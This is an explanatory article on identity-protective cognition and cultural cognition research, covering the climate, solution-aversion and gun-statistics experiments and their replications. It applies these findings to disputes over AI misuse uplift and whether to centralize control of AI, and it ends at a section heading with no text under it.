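# Identity-Protective Cognition and Factual Beliefs about AI Risk

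## What identity-protective cognition is and why it matters for AI risk

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to accept or reject factual claims depending on whether the claims fit the outlook of a group they value belonging to. In the 2000s, researchers in law and psychology used the idea to explain why Americans split along cultural lines over factual questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate or whether private gun ownership raises the crime rate. The same puzzle now arises with factual questions about artificial intelligence.

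Suppose two people disagree about whether only a few licensed companies should run the most capable AI systems. One says that a novice with a good chatbot can already do damage that used to take an expert. The other answers that the novice could have learned the same things in a library, and that defenders have the chatbot too. Both are making factual claims and may be sincere, but both may have formed their views on licensing for other reasons.

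Public arguments about AI do consist mostly of factual claims. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyze arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. It compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk and looked for the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. Causal claims made up 40% of these, forecasts 26%, and value judgments only 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether humanity could recover from a failure. The study made no claim about why people argued as they did, and someone defending a group identity would also argue in forecasts and causal claims.

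### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

The idea began in anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way of life they favor, and overlook the others. Their main case was pollution. Individualists like commerce, so they resist the claim that industry harms the environment, because accepting it would invite restrictions on business. People attached to hierarchy hear the same claim as an accusation against those in charge. Egalitarians believe it easily because they already see industry as a source of injustice.

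Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. People do this, mostly without noticing, because their groups give them status, self-esteem and practical help, and holding a belief the group rejects puts all of that at risk. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, which means reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan proposes it as one mechanism for cultural cognition, his term for the hypothesis that people form beliefs about risks and related facts in line with their cultural values. Douglas and Wildavsky had argued that such beliefs persist because they sustain the group, and critics objected that this treats a group as an agent. Kahan's explanation relies on individual psychology instead.

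Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that identity-protective cognition can be rational for an ordinary citizen. One person's opinion about the climate has no real effect on the climate but can greatly affect that person's friendships. The same argument applies to most people's opinions about AI. It applies less well to the few legislators, advisers and laboratory staff whose beliefs about misuse do change policy, although their professional standing may also depend on sharing their colleagues' beliefs.

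Kahan takes his strongest survey evidence from a study of the white male effect, the tendency of white men to rate all sorts of hazards lower than women and minorities do. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, proposed that the gap came from the men with the most to lose, those who valued hierarchy and drew their status from positions of authority. In a national sample of 1,800 Americans, the racial difference in environmental concern disappeared once the researchers accounted for hierarchy and individualism. The gender difference also disappeared once they accounted for the extreme skepticism of white men who favored hierarchy. These results fit the theory well, but the survey didn't ask anyone to weigh new evidence, so it shows much more about who believes what than about how they came to believe it.

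### Two scales, and where libertarians and statists fall on them

Kahan measures a person's cultural worldview on two scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and has 13 items in its full version, such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The second runs from individualism to communitarianism and has 17, such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Respondents mark how much they agree with each item, and their two totals place them at a single point on a map. Earlier researchers used a separate scale for each worldview, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory then gave no clear prediction about what that person would fear.

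The scales correlate only modestly with left-right ideology. *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 1*, a post from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, reports that hierarchy correlates with conservatism at about 0.4 and individualism at about 0.25. In one of the group's studies, worldview predicted people's beliefs about laws that require mentally ill patients to accept treatment, while party and ideology did not.

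Disputes about AI usually involve slightly different groups from Kahan's. Here, libertarians give priority to freedom from state control, egalitarians to equal power and standing, and statists to strong public authority. Only egalitarians have an obvious place on Kahan's map.

Libertarians belong near the individualist end of the second scale, but they can fall anywhere on the first. Kahan describes a hierarchical individualist as a cowboy who resents outside interference with his ranch and runs it by strict rank. A programmer who distrusts the state and thinks nobody should outrank anyone else is just as libertarian but falls in a different quadrant. Psychologists have also studied libertarians as a separate group. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) used 16 measures on a web sample that included 11,994 self-identified libertarians.

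The statist is harder to place. Eleven of the 17 items on the second scale mention government, so the scale does pick up attitudes to the state. But a communitarian may want neighbors, churches or unions, rather than government, to look after people. None of the 30 items on the two scales covers the police, surveillance or the armed forces, which are the powers most relevant to controlling a dangerous technology. (An older hierarchy scale, by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, did cover military preparedness and police wiretaps.) A voter who dislikes welfare programs and business regulation, but would support putting advanced AI under the defense department, could therefore score as an individualist.

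Trust in government is a further variable, since people can want the state to do more without thinking that the present one is honest and competent. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured ideology and trust in government separately in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, and neither predicted support for regulating AI. They measured ideology with a left-right question, so the result does not rule out an effect of worldview.

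### Two factual questions behind the argument about control

In this debate, centralization means giving control of advanced AI to a state, a regulator or a few companies. The opposite in practice is releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Much of the case for or against centralization depends on two quantities.

Misuse uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. If a search engine and a textbook would have served an attacker just as well, uplift is near zero and restricting access does little to improve safety. The offense-defense balance is whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. If defenders gain more, wide access may be the safer policy, because everyone with something to protect can use the technology.

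People often confuse uplift with the balance between offense and defense, but uplift can be large while the balance favors defense. In an invented example, 1,000 people would attempt some attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, for an expected 0.1 successes. If AI raises each attacker's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 1, a tenfold uplift. If defenders also use AI and stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the expected number falls to 0.05, half of what it was before anyone had AI. Showing that uplift is large is therefore not enough to show that access should be narrow.

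Even both numbers together would not settle the matter, because a government or company that alone controls a powerful system can abuse it. For some people the size of the uplift is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their mind about the larger dispute. For others, no plausible figure would outweigh their fear of whoever ends up in charge. These people have no need to dispute the uplift figure, so if they do, that is a reason to suspect that something other than the evidence is influencing them.

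### What the theory predicts for AI

If the theory applies to AI, we would expect libertarians to discount dangers whose obvious remedy is state control, giving low estimates of uplift and feeling confident that defenders will win. LeCun's podcast argument fits this pattern, whatever his politics. He holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and that AI advances spread too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. The libertarian case also resembles solution aversion, which is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes its remedy. Unlike identity-protective cognition, though, solution aversion doesn't depend on belonging to a group.

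Identity-protective cognition should lead statists, by contrast, to stress the risks of letting anyone download AI with dangerous capabilities. It should also make them slow to accept evidence that a central authority would misuse its position or do the job badly.

Egalitarians can be expected to worry most about concentrated power, corporate or state, and this may split them. They would readily believe warnings about misuse that sound like criticism of reckless companies, but may doubt the same warnings if they sound like a pretext for giving those companies a monopoly. Some survey evidence supports expecting a split. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, sorted 40,960 respondents from 24 countries into eleven value profiles without using their opinions of AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the profiles, and most of the variation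 was within them. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that the same values can favor AI when people see it as progress and count against it when they see it as surveillance or centralized power. However, their question about AI was very general and did not address uplift.

Kahan expects identity-protective cognition only where a position on a factual question has become a recognized badge of group membership, so these predictions depend on whether that has happened with beliefs about AI risk. If opinions about misuse uplift are not yet badges, people have little standing in a group to protect by holding them, and the theory gives no reason to expect a sharp divide. Koçak and colleagues suggest that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity. No known study directly measures whether libertarian, egalitarian or statist commitments predict beliefs about misuse uplift or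 the offense-defense balance.

### Other reasons why values and beliefs line up

If a survey found the predicted pattern, identity protection would be one of at least six possible explanations. The simplest alternative is that people start from different priors, meaning the probabilities they give a claim before seeing new evidence. A person's prior might come from a career in biosecurity or a memory of earlier technology scares that came to nothing, and the same experiences may well have shaped their politics.

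People also trust different sources. Some defer to AI companies' safety teams, some prefer superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), and some believe neither. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that differences in trust explain most of the data usually offered as proof of motivated reasoning equally well. A skeptic who honestly distrusts scientists ends up with the same belief as one who interprets the evidence to reach a preferred conclusion, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the belief alone. The remedies differ, since the first skeptic might listen to a messenger he trusts and the second would not.

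People may instead take a party cue, a signal that their party or its leaders hold a position, and adopt that position without weighing any evidence. This may be reasonable for someone with no time to study AI. Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a founder whose product runs on an open-weight model has a financial interest in the model being harmless. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between occupation and support for regulating AI, but this is only weak evidence against self-interest, because an occupation question in a general survey would barely capture the few people with the most at stake.

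Finally, causation may run the other way. A person might become convinced that AI lets lone individuals do terrible things, and for that reason come to favor a stronger state. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation. This could be because worry leads people to support regulation or because people who like regulation worry more easily, and a single survey taken at one date cannot show which came first.

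### Disagreement without bias

Updating means changing a probability after seeing new evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of a claim equal its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the best AI models make a novice much more able to carry out a serious attack, and Ben thinks there is a 70% chance (7 to 3). A careful trial then reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%, and Ben's become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Ann still thinks the claim is probably false, while Ben is more confident that it is true. Neither is biased, because both gave the trial the same weight. If three more independent trials gave equally strong evidence for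 the claim, Ann would be at 95% and Ben above 99%.

Bias would mean giving the same evidence a different weight because of its conclusion. To detect it, we need to know how each person would have weighed an equally good trial with the opposite result.

| | Before | Trial reports uplift | Equally good trial reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, fair weighing | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| Ben, fair weighing | 70% | 87.5% | 44% |
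| Ann, ignoring unwelcome results | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Ben, ignoring unwelcome results | 70% | 87.5% | 70% |

After a trial that reports uplift, the fair Ben and the biased Ben end up with the same estimate. Kahan makes a related point with six imaginary Democrats and Republicans who all give a climate study a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of them have already read it and so do not update again, and the partisan gap widens even though nobody has treated the study unfairly.

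In a harder case, a prior reasonably affects how far someone trusts the source. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that the laboratory behind the trial is reliable. A reliable laboratory always gets the right answer, and an unreliable one reports uplift half the time whatever the truth. The report again has a likelihood ratio of 3, so Ann and Ben go to 43% and 87.5% as before. But Ann's trust in the laboratory falls to 29%, because it reported something she thought unlikely, while Ben's rises to 58%. When the same laboratory next reports on some unrelated danger, Ann should give its report a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and Ben should give it 3.8. An experimenter who tested them at that point would see two people weigh identical evidence differently, in line with their earlier opinions, and might well call it bias.

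The harm in judging evidence by prior beliefs depends on how much people rely on them. Kahan uses the term confirmation bias for people who weigh evidence only by what they already believe, and who can stay wrong however good the evidence gets. People who combine prior belief with sound criteria will still move toward the truth, but more slowly, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*. In identity-protective cognition, the weight people give evidence depends instead on what their group would like to be true.

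Experimenters try to isolate identity-protective cognition by holding the evidence fixed and changing only what is at stake for the group. In one study that Kahan describes, people watched a film of a protest after researchers told some of them that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were gay-rights advocates. Among viewers given the same description, those with opposing worldviews disagreed about what the protesters had physically done, such as whether they had blocked people's way. Distrust of a source cannot easily explain this, because the viewers saw the film themselves. They might still have relied on honest expectations about how each kind of protester behaves to interpret ambiguous footage. That explanation is harder to defend when the evidence is a table of numbers with one correct reading, as in the gun-control experiment that Kahan and others ran.

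## Climate change: worldview, science literacy and belief

Researchers have tested the theory more on climate change than on any other dispute. The scientific evidence is strong, yet Americans have argued about climate change for decades. A common explanation is that much of the public doesn't understand the science. If so, people who know more science and handle numbers better should worry more about the climate and disagree with one another less.

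Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change*, tested both predictions on a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults, surveyed in January 2010. Respondents rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity from 0 to 10. They also completed a 12-item version of the worldview scales and answered eight basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 arithmetic and probability problems. Only 3% of the sample solved the hardest problem.

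Concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy rose (a correlation of -0.05) and as numeracy rose (-0.09). Worldview was much more strongly related to concern. Hierarchical individualists, who scored in the top half of both worldview scales, rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians, in the bottom half of both, rated it at 7.4.

In the best-known result, concern about climate change rose a little with science literacy among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and fell a little among hierarchical individualists (-0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the respondents best equipped to understand the evidence.

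That widening is real but small. Take people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. The published coefficients imply that the two camps were about 4.7 points apart among people with low test scores and about 5.6 points apart among people with high ones. So most of the gap was already there among people who knew little science. Kahan and colleagues also asked about nuclear power, and the comparison is useful:

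| Variation in perceived risk explained by | Climate change | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Science literacy and numeracy | 1% | 9% |
| The same, plus worldview | 30% | 15% |
| The same, plus the interaction between them | 31% | 16% |

The interaction between worldview and science literacy is barely statistically significant for climate change. It is safer to conclude only that science literacy did not narrow the gap between people with different worldviews in the survey, which is still enough to reject the idea that ignorance explains the dispute.

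Kahan and colleagues suggest that knowledge does not help because skilled reasoners use their skill to find evidence for their group's position and to explain away evidence against it. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues shun him for worrying about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who would be treated much the same way for calling the scientific consensus a hoax. They offer this explanation provisionally and call for experiments to test it.

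They were right to be cautious, because other explanations fit a survey like this one just as well. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely, so they may know better what their party's leaders say. They may also read more, mostly from sources they already trust. Two honest people who start from different priors and read different things for ten years would end up further apart than two people who read nothing.

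### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tried to observe the process directly. They invented a climate scientist with a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities and membership in the National Academy of Sciences, and described him to 1,500 American adults as the author of a book. Some respondents read that he considered climate change an established risk, while others read that he thought the evidence was unsettled. All respondents then said whether they considered him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

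When he warned of the danger, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he expressed doubt, egalitarian communitarians were more than 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to accept him. His credentials were the same in both versions. The researchers found the same pattern with invented experts on nuclear waste and concealed-handgun laws: people's judgments depended on whether the expert agreed with their side.

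This could explain how both sides believe that science supports them. Suppose someone who sincerely respects scientists hears from ten of them, nine of whom say that humans are warming the climate. If he decides that eight of the nine are not really experts, he is left with one scientist on each side and wrongly concludes that the field is split.

The experiment improves on the survey because the researchers assigned the scientist's position at random, so the position must have caused the difference in ratings. But the experiment cannot separate loyalty to a group from reliance on a prior. As with Ann, Ben and the laboratory, a surprising claim is a fair reason to trust its source somewhat less. Someone who has read a good deal about the climate and meets a professor who calls the evidence unsettled has some reason to doubt the professor's expertise. A gap of 50 to 70 points still seems like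 a lot for one opinion to produce given the scientist's credentials, but firm enough priors could produce it even if people gave no thought to their group's opinion of them.

### Changing the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay suspected that many climate skeptics doubt global warming because they dislike the proposed remedies, such as carbon taxes and regulation. On their account, these people find it easier to doubt the warming than to accept it and still oppose the remedies. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested the idea in four studies, some correlational and some experimental.

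In one experiment reported by Duke University's news service (Duke Today, 2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for addressing the rise. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for instance through green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

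Democrats could have been unaffected because they reason better, or because neither remedy bothered them. The fourth study helps decide between these explanations because it used a remedy that liberals dislike. It paired the problem of violent home break-ins with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws, so the tendency doesn't seem limited to one party.

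These effects are striking, but their exact sizes may not be reliable. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. The climate result may also have explanations other than motivated disbelief. A Republican who sees a warming forecast next to a carbon tax may infer that the forecast comes from campaigners and discount it for that reason. Or he may believe the forecast but deny it because the survey gives him no better way to object to the tax.

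*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment on the same theme, with about 1,500 participants in the United States and 1,500 in England. A working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, gives the details. Everyone read the same article, a composite of two real papers, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought and that planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster. Participants then rated how valid the research was.

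Participants read different news stories beforehand. In one, scientists responded to the research by demanding even stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the environment to offset warming, such as machines that remove carbon from the air. A control group read about a town board and the cost of traffic lights. The theory predicts that geoengineering will appeal to hierarchical individualists because it presents human ingenuity and industry as the solution rather than the cause.

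The two camps were closer together after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. On a standardized scale, hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 higher (p = 0.03) and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower (p = 0.01). Slightly more than half of the convergence therefore came from egalitarian communitarians, who trusted the same research less when the remedy was technological. The result is only indirect evidence that opponents of emission limits became more open to the science, because Kahan and colleagues grouped people by worldview, not by their opinion of emission limits.

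Compared with the control group, though, the geoengineering story did not narrow the gap in how people rated the study. In the American sample, the emissions story widened that gap and the geoengineering story did not. The gap in how seriously people took climate risk did not change significantly between the conditions. Kahan and colleagues reply that nobody meets science under control conditions, since people generally hear about climate research in the middle of an argument about what to do. That is a fair point about practice, but the experiment better supports the claim that a proposed remedy can widen the gap than the claim that one can narrow it.

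The experimenters also changed more than the remedy. The emissions story came with pictures of smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, and the geoengineering story with pictures of carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness. Any of these might have contributed to the result. In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, a 2015 post on the website Skeptical Science, Andy Skuce rejected the result altogether because he considered its premise about geoengineering wrong. The researchers' descriptions of geoengineering are at least inconsistent. Their abstract calls it a supplement to limits on emissions, while participants read scientists recommending it as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. An advocate who used this approach would have to decide which description was true.

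The experiment gives some evidence against the fear that talk of a technical fix makes people complacent. Participants who read the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned about the climate than the control group, by 0.13 on the standardized scale.

### Objections to the theory

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, has been the most persistent critic of cultural cognition theory, starting with a conceptual critique in 2015. His basic objection is that the theory has little to do with culture. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a research review, includes this among the standing criticisms, noting that the theory defines culture poorly and confuses it with values and ideology.

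The scales give the complaint some force. All six individualism items in the 2012 survey are about government, and the scale built from them predicted concern about a problem whose usual remedy is government action. That correlation could come from identity, but it could equally come from solution aversion or from political opinions that don't depend on group identity.

Kahan answers that worldview, party and ideology are all imperfect indicators of a person's group allegiance, which can't be observed directly, and that researchers should use whichever indicator works best. In the 2012 data, worldview worked better. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and was only slightly conservative, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic and was only slightly liberal. Yet the two were further apart on climate risk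 than party and ideology alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. This shows that the worldview scales measure something that party labels miss, but not that it is a wish to keep one's standing in a group.

Critics also question how much the scales explain. In the 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the older worldview scales accounted for only about 5 to 10% of the variation in perceived risk. Defenders can reply that, according to *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, worldviews explain perceptions of a wide range of risks better than education, income, personality or political ideology do. In the 2012 survey, adding worldview raised the explained share of variation by 29 percentage points for climate change but by only 6 for nuclear power. Knowing a person's worldview would therefore still reveal rather little about their opinion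 of nuclear power, a technology that Douglas and Wildavsky's theory ought to handle easily.

The worldview scales predict climate beliefs less well outside the United States, or at least less consistently. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018), in *Relationships among Conspiratorial Beliefs, Conservatism and Climate Scepticism across Nations*, compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that ideology was linked to climate skepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than anywhere else. In most of the other countries the link was weak. Another cross-national study, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, likewise describes wide variation between countries in how well party and values explain climate concern. England seems to fall in between, since the worldview scales divided Kahan's English participants clearly,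 though less sharply than the Americans.

Kahan can accommodate this. He holds that most risks, from power lines to the side effects of antibiotics, never become entangled with group identity, and that climate change is a pathological exception. On that view, the same factual belief can signal group membership in Ohio but not in Portugal. But the theory then needs a way to identify in advance which issues will become tied to group identity. If the only sign of this is that people have already divided over an issue, the theory will fit whatever the surveys find and won't help predict what happens with a new technology.

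Researchers disagree most sharply about the evidence on what happens when people learn that scientists agree. If people accept only experts whose views suit them, announcing a consensus should leave them as divided as before, or more so. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, say that the prediction of greater division has largely failed, and that scientific information about the climate generally does not backfire. Kahan and Carpenter, in *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'*, answered a related criticism by citing a National Academy of Sciences report, which lists the debunking of the "deficit model" (the idea that political conflict comes from public ignorance of the science) among the most critical achievements of laboratory research. Both sides can be right, because people can learn a fact when someone tells them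 even though ignorance doesn't explain the conflict.

The experiments randomly assign a scientist's position or a proposed remedy, but nobody can randomly assign a worldview. They show that people with different worldviews respond differently to the same message. This is more than a correlation between values and beliefs, but it doesn't establish that worldview causes the difference. Something correlated with worldview, such as religion, occupation or watching a particular news channel, might cause it instead. Persson, Sahlin and Wallin (2015), in *Climate change, values, and the cultural cognition thesis*, add that beliefs may shape values as well as the other way round. Following the same people for years, to see whether their worldviews or their beliefs change first, would be a better test than any single survey, though a third factor could still have changed both.

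### Why the remedy matters most for AI

Solution aversion is probably the part of this research that applies most directly to AI. The usual proposals for preventing misuse, such as licensing, government testing before release, and limits on open-weight models, all give more control to a central authority. People who dislike central authority therefore have the same motive to doubt misuse uplift that the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study had to doubt the warming forecast. The climate studies make it plausible that this motive affects beliefs about AI, but they do not show that it does.

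This hypothesis is more promising than identity protection in one respect, since it doesn't require beliefs about uplift to have become signs of group membership. A person only has to know what remedy is proposed and dislike it. The effect could therefore appear among people who follow AI policy closely before the wider public has taken sides.

A test of solution aversion has to separate doubting that a problem is real from setting a high bar for acting on it. Suppose that licensing would prevent 20 units of harm if uplift is large, and none if it isn't. A libertarian who considers licensing as bad as 10 units of harm should support it only if he thinks the chance of large uplift is above 50%. A statist who considers it as bad as 2 units should support it at anything above 10%. If both think the chance is 30%, they will disagree about licensing but agree about the facts, and neither is biased.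 The libertarian would show solution aversion if his estimate fell from 30% to 15% when someone mentioned licensing.

An experimenter could look for exactly that. She would show everyone the same trial of misuse uplift, attach a proposal for federal licensing for half of them and a proposal to subsidize open defensive tools for the rest, and then ask everyone how likely it is that uplift is large. Libertarians who gave lower answers in the licensing group would be showing solution aversion. Statists might well show the reverse, doubting the danger, or doubting that it called for anything so loose, when the remedy was more openness. (Campbell and Kay's gun-law study is a reason to expect the tendency on both sides.)

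The experimenter would need to ensure that the people who ran the trial had no connection to the remedy. Some warnings about misuse come from companies that might gain if regulators shut out smaller competitors, and a person who discounts those warnings may be reacting to their source. If an independent group ran the trial and someone unconnected with it proposed the remedy, it would be hard to attribute a difference between the two halves to distrust of the source.

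## Gun control: do people misread data that threaten their side?

Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, used survey data to argue that Americans' positions on gun control come from their worldviews. Egalitarians and people who value solidarity tend to support it, while those who value hierarchy or individualism tend to oppose it. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Gun Risk Perceptions*, guns are associated with traditional roles such as father, protector and provider, and with virtues such as self-reliance and courage. On this view, a study of homicide rates changes few minds because people accept or dismiss it according to what guns mean to them. Braman and Kahan advised academics to spend less effort measuring the effects of gun laws and more helping citizens argue openly about the values that divide them.

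Critics pointed out in *Fact-free gun policy?* that, in the same analysis, the cultural measures and respondents' social, religious and regional backgrounds together explained only 8% of the variation in attitudes to gun control. Worldview was the best available predictor, but a weak one. Facts could explain much of the other 92%, though some of it is surely noise, since a survey question is a crude measure of opinion.

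Neither side in that exchange had given people gun statistics and watched how they read them.

### The experiment

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2013 with 1,111 American adults, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They told some participants that a city government was deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. These participants then saw a table of invented results. Yu and Opfer (2024) reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* and give its figures. The last column below shows the calculation participants had to do themselves.

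| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share of cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban and in 21 of the 128 without one, so crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. To see this, a reader has to calculate both rates and compare them. Someone who reads only the top row (223 increases and 75 decreases with a ban) or only the first column (223 increases with a ban and 107 without one) would conclude that bans raise crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

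The researchers made a second gun version by swapping the column headings, so that the same numbers now showed bans raising crime. Two more versions kept the numbers but replaced the cities with patients, some of whom had used a new skin cream, and crime with rashes that got better or worse. The skin cream versions measured how well people handle the arithmetic when their group has nothing at stake. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

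Across all four versions of the problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many took a shortcut. Among people in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream problem right, but only 57% got the gun problem right.

Errors on the gun problem also varied with politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who had answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer supported their side. Among those who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. On the skin-cream problem, the two parties did about equally well at both levels of numeracy.

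Numeracy helped people read the data correctly mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. A highly numerate conservative Republican was 21 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to recognize that crime had risen under a ban, but only 3 points more likely to recognize that it had fallen. For liberal Democrats, the gap was 32 points when crime had fallen and 11 when it had risen.

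Kahan and colleagues infer that people take the shortcut, stop there if they like the answer, and do the division only if they don't. A Democrat glancing at the table above would think that bans raise crime. She would dislike that answer, look again and, if she is good with numbers, find her mistake. A Republican would get the same first impression and move on. This account explains why skill could widen the gap. It also fits the data better than the simpler idea that everyone ticked their party's answer, because less numerate people could have done that as easily as anyone else.

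The result fitted the 2012 climate survey, in which science literacy did not narrow the gap between worldviews, and seemed to provide the experimental evidence that the survey lacked. But the 20-point widening had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as small as 4.

Kahan and colleagues also found, without having predicted it, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that a ban raised crime. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, already expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, expectation alone changed how people read the table about as much as politics did among the less numerate. Critics later based their main objection on the difference between expecting a conclusion and wanting it.

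### What the replications found

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced the finding, six that failed to and three with mixed results. The successful replication was an Australian study, *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), which changed the topic of the problem to climate change. The count depends partly on what qualifies as reproducing the finding. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and say they reproduced the effect, but they did not find that the more numerate were more polarized. Stagnaro and colleagues list this study as a failure, which seems right because the extra polarization made the original result surprising.

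After Ballarini and Sloman in 2017 reported a failure to replicate the effect, Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan also argued that the effect should appear only in large samples that resemble the American public, and several of the failed attempts had used small convenience samples.

That defense became harder to maintain as the samples grew. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Yu and Opfer report that the replication found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, so more numerate people were not generally further apart politically.

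Stagnaro and colleagues addressed the complaint about samples by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Participants saw the original numbers presented as data on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, but by about the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110).

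On guns alone, the pattern leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. The political gap was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and about 2 points among those above the median, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Only about a fifth of the sample, some 470 people, saw the gun problem, compared with roughly 550 people in the 2013 experiment, so the evidence on guns is thinner than the total sample size suggests. The political gap did not widen significantly with numeracy on any of the five topics, though taxes came closest (p = 0.069).

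Yu and Opfer's own replication, with 1,000 Americans recruited online, also did not find that numeracy magnified the effect of political outlook. It is weaker evidence than the Stagnaro study because over half the participants were Democrats and overall accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance.

So the political gap in answers holds up, but its growth with numeracy mostly does not. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), a meta-analysis, supports the existence of a political gap. It pooled experiments on whether people judge the same information more favorably when it supports their politics, and found an average correlation of 0.245, with about equal bias among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The average correlation means that politics explains roughly 6% of the variation in people's judgments.

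The 2013 result's failure to hold up is mildly good news for arguments about AI. Many of the people who dispute misuse uplift are highly numerate, and the result would have been a reason to expect more bias from them. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs on a range of contested scientific issues, with very little sign of motivated reasoning.

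### Wanting a conclusion and expecting it

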